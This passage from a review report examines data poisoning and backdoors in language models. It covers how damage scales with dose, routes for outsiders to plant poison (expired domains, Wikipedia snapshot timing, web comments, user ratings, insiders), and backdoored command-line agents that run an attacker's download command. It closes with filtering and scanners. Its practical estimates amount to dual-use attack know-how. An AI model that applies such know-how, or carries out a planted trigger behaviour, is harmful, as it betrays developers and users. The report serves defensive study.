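Their answer is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They worked it out exactly for a simple form of regression, in which a learner estimates P unknown quantities from D examples and each example bears on only one of them. The chance that a clean example is larger than t is t^(−q), so a small q means that extreme examples are common. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples with a cap. A low cap throws away useful information, while a high one lets poisoned examples pull harder on the estimates. With the best possible cap, the damage depends on how many examples there are for each unknown:

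| Clean data | Damage grows in proportion to | Exponent if q = 2 | Effect of cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples per unknown | ε^(q/(q+2)) | 0.5 | Damage falls to a tenth |
| Very many examples per unknown | ε^(2−2/q) | 1 | Damage falls to a hundredth |

When only a few clean examples bear on an unknown, a single poisoned one can dominate the estimate, and the poisoning rate determines only how many unknowns the attacker hits. When clean examples are plentiful, poisoned ones affect every estimate, but only slightly. Halder and colleagues simulated the regression, and the results matched both exponents.

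The evidence from language models is less direct. Halder and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text with two kinds of poison. One kind taught a model to answer a trigger with random characters, and the other taught it to answer in French. The damage rose with the poisoning rate, and both C and a changed during training and with model size. The researchers connect this with the regression by assuming that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model whose training stops early has not yet learned from the weakest signals in its data. This requires a heavy-tailed pattern, which they found in one model with 168 million parameters. They describe the connection as a hypothesis.

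The theory neither supports nor contradicts the finding about 250 documents, because Halder and colleagues analysed only perplexity on clean text. Their poison contained triggers, but they did not analyse whether the triggers worked. They also used higher poisoning rates than researchers who study backdoors. The near-constant number does not apply to the loss of general quality, which their work shows depends on the share of poison. Both results can be true of the same documents. If the power law held at very low rates, which nobody has checked, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.00016% would cut the general damage about 620-fold with an exponent of 1, or 25-fold with an exponent of 0.5. That would help explain how a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor without making the model noticeably worse.

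### Medical falsehoods and brand preferences

An attacker who wants to teach a model a falsehood needs no trigger, but the training data usually contains the right answer as well. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

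A rate of 0.001% is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. In that model's 260 billion tokens, it would come to roughly 1,550 documents of the same length. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because Alber and colleagues measured a higher chance of harmful answers, while Souly and colleagues measured a behaviour that appears almost every time.

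The amount of poisoned data needed to plant a falsehood probably depends on how often clean text mentions the subject. Alber and colleagues counted mentions of medical concepts in The Pile and found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. Most of the mentions came from biomedical papers and abstracts. If competition from clean text protects a model, a false claim about an obscure drug should be easier to plant than one about strokes. That would be troubling, because patients and doctors are also less likely to notice an error about a drug they rarely encounter.

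A newer experiment gives a clearer picture of how the effect grows with the dose. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text in the style of public discussions that favoured one of two named entities, and measured how often a model preferred the favoured one. These are the results for their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, before any fine-tuning:

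| Poisoning rate | Preference for the favoured entity | Change from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | – |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | +3.0 points |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | +9.5 points |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | +18.6 points |

A hundred times more poison had about six times the effect. There was no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents, and even at the highest poisoning rate, the model still preferred the other entity about a quarter of the time. Instruction tuning then removed more than half of the effect. Base models of different sizes shifted by similar amounts at the same poisoning rate, particularly at the higher rates, as one would expect if the poison's share of the dataset matters for this kind of attack. A propagandist can therefore have some effect with a small amount of text, but a large shift in opinion may still require an amount that grows in proportion to the dataset.

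### Other backdoors, other numbers

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex backdoors need more poison. Later experiments, mostly on fine-tuning, suggest that they do. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested a very simple behaviour, in which a model answers a harmful request with the word "Sure" when the trigger is present. The results were similar for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "Sure" and then stopped, so the backdoor worked but produced no harmful content.

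*SilentCall* (2026) tested a harder behaviour, a hidden call to an outside tool, in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Its results support counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in a dataset where 750 would have been almost half the total, and the poisoned share did not predict success. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than in the earlier fine-tuning tests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also began to make the hidden call without the trigger, so an attacker could not simply add more poison.

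In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the hardest case so far. They poisoned only the pretraining data and then checked whether the finished agent would run an attacker's command. They counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Number that failed | Number that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
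| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuning | The word "Sure" | 20 | About 50 |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Running a command | None (2,500 was the lowest tested) | 2,500, on 1.4% of prompts |

The weak result in the last row comes from a different test than the gibberish experiment, so it isn't a failed replication. Hu and colleagues tried to implant a harder behaviour that had to survive post-training, and they ran each of the lower doses only once. Their documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them held only slightly more text than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Still, the effect of 2,500 documents was weak enough that the 250 figure may not hold for dangerous backdoors. With about 500,000 documents,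 or 0.1% of the data, success in a comparable run rose to 20%.

None of these later experiments repeats the central test of keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the pretraining data. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. The largest dataset in the original test had 260 billion tokens, less than a tenth the size of Dolma. In Dolma, 250 documents would make up about 0.000014% of the tokens. The trend may well continue at that size, since it showed no sign of weakening between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, but this is an extrapolation.

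Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the filters that a developer would normally apply. A quality filter could easily catch a page of random characters. Anthropic argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could always make that page longer.

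## Can an outsider get poisoned data into a training set?

Most early experiments on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to show how an outsider could change widely used datasets. They described two methods, one based on expired web addresses and one on Wikipedia, and, without poisoning anything, measured how well each would have worked.

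### Expired web addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture, because storing and republishing billions of pictures would be expensive and legally risky. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes when the list is already years old. In the meantime, some website owners let their domain names lapse. Anyone can then buy the domain and put a different picture at the listed address, and later users will download it with the original caption.

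Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. They tested the attack by training an image model on a private copy of the dataset. For each picture they wanted the model to mislabel, they replaced 1,000 images in the copy, using only domains that $1,000 could buy. The model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the pictures they targeted. In a second test, a filter for sexual images wrongly flagged about 90% of the harmless pictures they had chosen.

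Older datasets are more exposed, since more of their domains have lapsed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in a collection of faces from 2010, but only 0.3% in a large collection from 2022. New datasets are also exposed, because domains can lapse while the data is being compiled. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to them. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, though they found no sign that anyone had tried.

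### Wikipedia snapshots

The second method matters more for language models. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and offers them periodic copies, called snapshots, instead. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the vandalized article first, the bad text stays in that snapshot permanently.

The program worked through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Roughly a third of the corrections in Wikipedia's edit history took more than an hour. From this, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

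The researchers consider such high rates unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. But an attacker planting a backdoor may need far less than 6.5%. The 250 documents that worked in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would be well under 0.01% of English Wikipedia, which has millions of articles.

### What the dataset keepers changed

Carlini and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six now come with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. A user who checks the hashes can discard every picture that has changed since the maintainer listed it. The researchers also added this check as an option to the most popular download program.

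The check discards a lot of data. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. It seems that websites had resized or re-encoded most of the others. The maintainers of LAION-400M therefore made the check optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors could remove bad edits. They estimated that editors catch about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they adopted either proposal.

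Neither defence works for an ordinary web crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls poisoning at this scale "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". The report illustrates the danger with a 2023 talk by Will Pearce, one of Carlini's co-authors, so it adds little independent evidence.

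### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get poisoned text into this much larger source by posting comments on other people's websites. Their hypothetical attacker has no access to the training process and doesn't know which pages a developer will use.

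Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability, which here means the chance that an attempt to put text on a web page gets that text into a finished training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the dataset's filters | 5.5% |

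The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release. For the second, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in the archived pages with poisoned ones, extracted the text with the program used for Dolma 3, and applied Dolma 3's filters in turn. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left.

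These filters score whole pages, so a short comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, telling it which versions had survived. The survival rate did not improve significantly, presumably because a comment has little effect on the page's score.

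### How many comments would an attacker need?

An attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, but nearly 97% of them have no comment section and a program could skip those. Filters would discard many of the comments only because the page was not in English. If the other filters treat English pages like the rest, an attacker who posted only on English pages would need about 2,600 comments.

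The attack is also harder because the 3.4% figure includes pages with comments where a stranger can't post. In a separate sample of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% had a comment form that required no account. The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, matching that experiment would take about 8,400 comments in the training set, and the attacker would have to post more than 210,000 to get that many included.

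The biggest uncertainty is what would happen on real websites. Graf and colleagues simulated the injection to avoid harming anyone, and posted comments only on their own test installations of WordPress, the blogging software behind 85% of the pages with comments. They therefore did not measure how many comments spam filters would block or moderators would delete. They also did not estimate the chance that a crawler would return to a page while the comment was still up. If only one comment in a hundred lasted long enough, an attacker would have to post 630,000 comments instead of 6,300. Someone posting by machine might still manage that, but it would be much easier to notice.

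### Advertisements and rewritten text

Attackers can't currently get text into Common Crawl by buying advertisements, though this looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% of the slots did contain readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. The obstacle is technical rather than a security measure, and it might disappear if advertising networks changed how they deliver text.

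Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoned data, the researchers took pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
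| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by gibberish | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore protects much better against backdoors than against propaganda, because a nonsense word or a string of random characters looks like a mistake to correct, while a fluent opinion about cars fits in with the rest of the article. The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, but they could not plant the intended backdoor without the trigger.

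### What included comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues planted claims of this kind in their test of models' preferences. They used short question-and-answer texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and tested models of five sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on only clean examples of chat and safe behaviour removed more than half of the effect in the smallest model. The table shows how far the poison moved the models' preference when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

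| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept much less of the effect after fine-tuning. The difference between the two largest models probably means little, because each pair of names had only 20 test comparisons. The overall decline with size is good news for developers, whose commercial models are far larger than these, but the result comes from a single fine-tuning recipe.

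Most of the tests used comments labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Comments without labels would be the hardest to filter. They worked almost as well during pretraining, but they were the least durable on the largest model, where they had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

At the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, the shift after pretraining grew with model size, from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. The largest model had trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. This suggests that the total number of poisoned tokens matters for opinions too, at least until the effect levels off near 20 points.

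### Private filters

All of these estimates depend on one openly documented pipeline. The developers of the most capable models keep most of their filters secret, and their crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's, so nobody outside those companies can say whether the inclusion probability for their training sets is higher or lower than 0.13%.

A somewhat stricter filter would not change the conclusion much. If a company kept a tenth as many of the pages with comments, the attacker would need to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. But if the company deleted comment sections before training, no number of comments would be enough. Graf and colleagues recommend deleting them, or at least filtering comments separately. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. These measures cost little compared with training a large model, so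 a developer who takes the threat seriously could probably close this route. The attacker would then need to find another kind of page that accepts text from strangers.

Keeping filters secret also helps the defender, because an attacker can run Dolma 3's public filters but has to guess how a private company's work. Models for less widely spoken languages are probably the easiest targets. They have less clean text to train on, so the same number of poisoned comments makes up a larger share of their training data, and many of the smaller Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one.

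### How many organisations have open training data?

Most organisations that use machine learning don't train on the whole web. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), by the lead researchers of the earlier 139-person study, surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data, while 71.6% said that outsiders could not. The 6.6% figure may overstate exposure to poisoning, since outsiders who can see data can't necessarily change it.

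However, a closed dataset can still contain public data. Among participants with closed training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. Almost half of all participants (48.1%) also fine-tuned models that others had trained, so they could end up with a poisoned model without collecting any data themselves.

Grosse and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming attackers have too much access. In 13 of the 16 earlier poisoning papers they considered, the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data, but only about one in ten survey participants drew that share from public sources. The objection is fair for work on older classifiers but weaker for backdoors in language models, which require changing a far smaller share of the data. The survey dates from 2023 and excluded people who only used products such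 as ChatGPT, so it describes companies that built their own, often modest, models.

### Data contractors

Someone who works for a company that sells post-training data could submit poisoned data without having to get past a web crawler. *RLHFPoison* (2023) points out that the people who rank a model's answers could deliberately mis-rank them, and simulates this to make a model write longer answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by altering a published set of human ratings. Both experiments show that bad ratings can change a model, but neither tested whether a real supplier's quality checks would have caught them.

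Newer training methods rely less on human ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's answer is right, for instance in mathematics. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a small amount of poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor during this training too, and the trigger then makes the model ignore its safety training. Developers who replace human raters with a program therefore still have to trust whoever supplies the problems.

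An intruder could also attack a company that supplies training data. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a security breach in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the breach may have exposed sensitive data and, according to unconfirmed accounts, customers' datasets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which traced the breach to a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. The reports concern stolen information, not altered training data, but an intruder who can read a supplier's files may also be able to change them, and one supplier can serve several of the largest developers.

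### Shared datasets

Developers also download ready-made datasets from strangers, particularly if the data improves their results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data that raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models. The higher score gives developers a reason to use the data, whereas an ordinary poisoner tries to avoid making the model worse.

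They fine-tuned two small open models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on three tasks and in five scenarios. The score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. Some triggers were topics rather than odd strings of characters, so searching the data for strange words would not find them. In one task, for example, the model classified any text about AI as negative.

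In some scenarios, the attacker poisoned only the test questions, which developers are not supposed to train on. The researchers had a language model write new training examples based on those questions, then removed any that were too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. It survived rewriting better than the triggers in web pages did, probably because rewriting is more likely to remove a nonsense word than a subject.

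Wu and colleagues poisoned 2% to 10% of the source data, which is realistic for someone who publishes the whole dataset but far more than someone who posts comments could poison. They measured the improvement that might tempt a developer to use the data, but not how many developers would download it or inspect it first. A publisher also needs a good reputation before many people will use a dataset, and loses that reputation if anyone finds the poison.

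### User feedback

Companies that train on customers' ratings give every customer a small influence over the next model. Customers cannot write the model's answers, but in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this by asking a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and giving a positive rating whenever it chose the false one.

In their main simulation, they trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them malicious. Given two statements about an invented animal, the model then chose the false one 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. With false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from a baseline of 34% to 73%. As with backdoors, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share.

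The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. At moderate doses, it returned to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure programming was the exception, because the trained model left out a security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing something a model already does is easier than overriding facts it has learned. If so, malicious feedback would work better for reinforcing a model's existing flaws than for spreading invented facts.

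A second common training method produced a smaller effect, with the false answer gaining about 11% in the multiple-choice test. The researchers also could not test the safeguards in commercial products. A provider could limit how many ratings it uses from each account, which would stop someone with one account but not someone with hundreds.

### Insiders

The defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed depend on the dataset's maintainers being honest. A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder using a maintainer's account, could change the data and publish new hashes to match. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public record of each release, so that a maintainer could not secretly give one user different data from everyone else. This would make tampering easier to trace but would not prevent it.

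An employee with permission to edit a developer's training data is in an even stronger position, because he can add documents after the last filter has run. The chance that they end up in the training set is then close to 100%, compared with 0.13% for a stranger using web pages. The developer has to rely on limiting who can edit the data, having a second person review changes and recording who made them.

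## Does poisoning survive later training, and can it be found and removed?

Poisoned text in a training set can do harm only after the developer trains a model on it, turns the model into a product and releases it, and the planted behaviour may disappear along the way. If it survives, the harm continues until somebody finds and removes the behaviour or the developer retires the model. In the formula for expected loss, survival affects the chance of success, p. The time taken to find the poison determines the length of the attack, t, and the work of removing it makes up most of the recovery cost, r. A developer who never finds the poison may also train the next model on the same data.

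### Early evidence on survival

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that they survived ordinary safety training. Zhang and colleagues later planted poison as an outsider would, in 0.1% of the pretraining data, and then trained the models on clean examples and preferences. Three of their four attacks survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt, or state planted beliefs. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive, although its trigger still changed the model's answers, often into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

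The two experiments gave the attacker very different access. Hubinger and colleagues acted as the developer and used a large amount of malicious data just before safety training, which Zhang and colleagues doubt an outside attacker could do. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore better evidence about a dishonest developer, an insider or someone who publishes a tampered model than about a stranger who posts web pages.

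### From web text to a command-line agent

A command-line agent turns plain-language requests into commands for a computer to run. A backdoor in such an agent can do more damage than one in a chatbot, because the agent acts on its output. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning the pretraining data alone could plant such a backdoor.

They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. They first trained them on about 140,000 examples of shell commands, general chat and safe answers, then used preference training and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks that a program could check.

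The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can replace that program at any time, a single backdoor allows new attacks for as long as people use the model.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of an AI company. A user at that company might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after training.

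The poisoned documents also took two forms. Some were dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

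| Parameters | File path, prose | File path, dialogues | Rare string, prose | Rare string, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Prose worked far better than dialogues, even though the dialogues were closer to the situation in which the agent would encounter the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach the agent a habit, which clean dialogues later overwrite, while prose teaches it something more like a belief. Clean training shows the agent how to use its tools but doesn't contradict that belief. This is bad for defenders because prose is also harder to filter than transcripts with recognisable formatting.

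The results at each stage fit this explanation. After pretraining, the file path worked as a trigger on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, though the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the average rose to 92.0%, apparently because the model had learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed that average. File paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data also worked as triggers.

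Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. As finished agents, they handled shell commands about as well as the clean one. On a separate test set of ordinary shell requests, no poisoned agent issued the attacker's command.

### What the 92.7% figure leaves open

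Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries favours the attacker. On a single try, the agent issued the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. If every rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. Still, if an agent has many users, a common trigger will come up many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

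The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret, because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in a message or log beside an unrelated task, and they had excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Their controls did not include setup requests with other companies' paths, so the backdoor might respond to more than the intended trigger.

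The amount of poisoned data was also large. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of their short documents. At 0.0005% (500,000 tokens, or 2,500 documents), the rare string worked at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single tries. They did not test the file path at that rate. In five more runs with 250 poisoned documents, including one with the largest model and 100 billion tokens, no agent issued the command.

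The fixed dataset size leaves open whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters, but a few extra runs gave each model a dataset in proportion to its size. Three of the runs with the rare string had 50,000 poisoned documents each:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
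| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number nor the share explains these results. Each row has only one run, so the differences may be mostly chance. Even at a rate of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The clean training was also brief by commercial standards, particularly the 200 reinforcement-learning tasks, and it had no midtraining stage. Souly and colleagues found that enough clean training can weaken a backdoor, so a longer pipeline might remove more of it. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in much larger models, but they tested models only up to 4 billion parameters.

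### Why might larger models keep backdoors but lose preferences?

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of a planted brand preference after fine-tuning.

The form of the poison could partly explain why the trends run in opposite directions. Graf's comments were short questions and answers, which resemble the dialogues in the agent experiment more than the prose. Those dialogues had almost no lasting effect, even in the largest agent. But for the file path, their small effect did grow with model size, so the form cannot be the whole explanation.

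Another possibility is that larger models are better at telling contexts apart. A large model might learn that a rule applies only when the trigger is present. Clean training never includes the trigger, so it would not change the rule. The same model might learn that an opinion about cars belongs in web comments rather than in an assistant's answers, and drop it when fine-tuned into an assistant. This would explain both trends, but neither team tested it.

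The measurements also differ. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to two fixed sentences, which even a very small model can provide. An agent has to write a working command, so a small one might have learned the rule but be unable to follow it. The model sizes also barely overlap, because Graf's largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so fading may depend on the training recipe. A better test would put both kinds of poison, in both forms, into the same models.

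Simple backdoors have worked in some larger models. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models whose developers deliberately added harmless triggers to the pretraining data. The triggers made the models switch language more than 89% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, and more than 98% at 8 and 24 billion. Switching language is much easier than issuing a command, but these results give no reason to think that larger models are more resistant to backdoors.

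Few researchers can afford to pretrain large models just to poison them, so Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers include harmless backdoors in their own training runs. *Apertus* (2025) describes such a test. The developers of an open model put 50 harmless conversations into its pretraining data, twice each, to study whether so little poison could survive realistic post-training.

### Triggers that never appear in the data

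Developers can't always find a backdoor by searching the training data for its trigger and planted response. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either one into the training data.

Training on a text moves a model's weights in a particular direction. The method first calculates the direction in which the secret prompt and response would move the weights, then searches for other texts that move them in nearly the same direction. It measures the match by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical. Training on enough of these texts has some of the same effect as training on the secret itself.

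Bouaziz and colleagues left a detectable trace in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They checked whether the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, not whether the model would write it, so the result is weaker than it may sound. They intended the method for dataset owners who want to prove that somebody trained on their data. The attacker has to know the model's tokenizer and, in most of their tests, its design. They did not test whether the secret survived post-training.

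### Filtering and provenance

The indirect poison consisted of jumbled words, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of it. Filters probably work best on poison that looks this strange. Zhang and colleagues expected a perplexity filter to catch some of their gibberish documents, but thought their fluent brand comparisons would get past most filters. They tested neither prediction.

Hu and colleagues did not test filtering either. They added their poison to FineWeb, a public dataset, after its makers had filtered it. They argue that poison written as prose gives a filter little to detect, and that a filter would have to be almost perfect. In their main experiment, catching 99.5% of the poisoned documents would still leave about 2,500. With that many, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts.

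That argument may be too pessimistic for this attack. Every poisoned document contained the same web address, so a developer could search for instructions to download and run something that use the same address across thousands of unrelated documents. The search would be less useful if only a few hundred documents were poisoned, or if the attack didn't depend on a fixed address.

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each document came from and giving more weight to sources that are harder to tamper with. Graf and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of pages where strangers can post without an account. Hu and colleagues recommend trusted sources over anonymous web text. Neither team measured how much poison this would keep out, or how much useful text a developer would lose. Provenance would not help if an intruder altered a trusted supplier's files. But good records let a developer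 who finds one poisoned document look for others from the same source.

### Scanners for finished models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, picks out strings that recur in them, and tests whether those strings change the model's output and internal attention patterns in suspicious ways.

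According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the thirteen. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, that scanner would flag about 50 clean models for each backdoored one it caught, and someone would have to investigate them all.

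The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). The scanner is also likely to struggle with triggers that depend on context. It may therefore have trouble finding the file-path backdoor, which many different paths can set off, although the backdoor's fixed command is the kind of output the scanner looks for.

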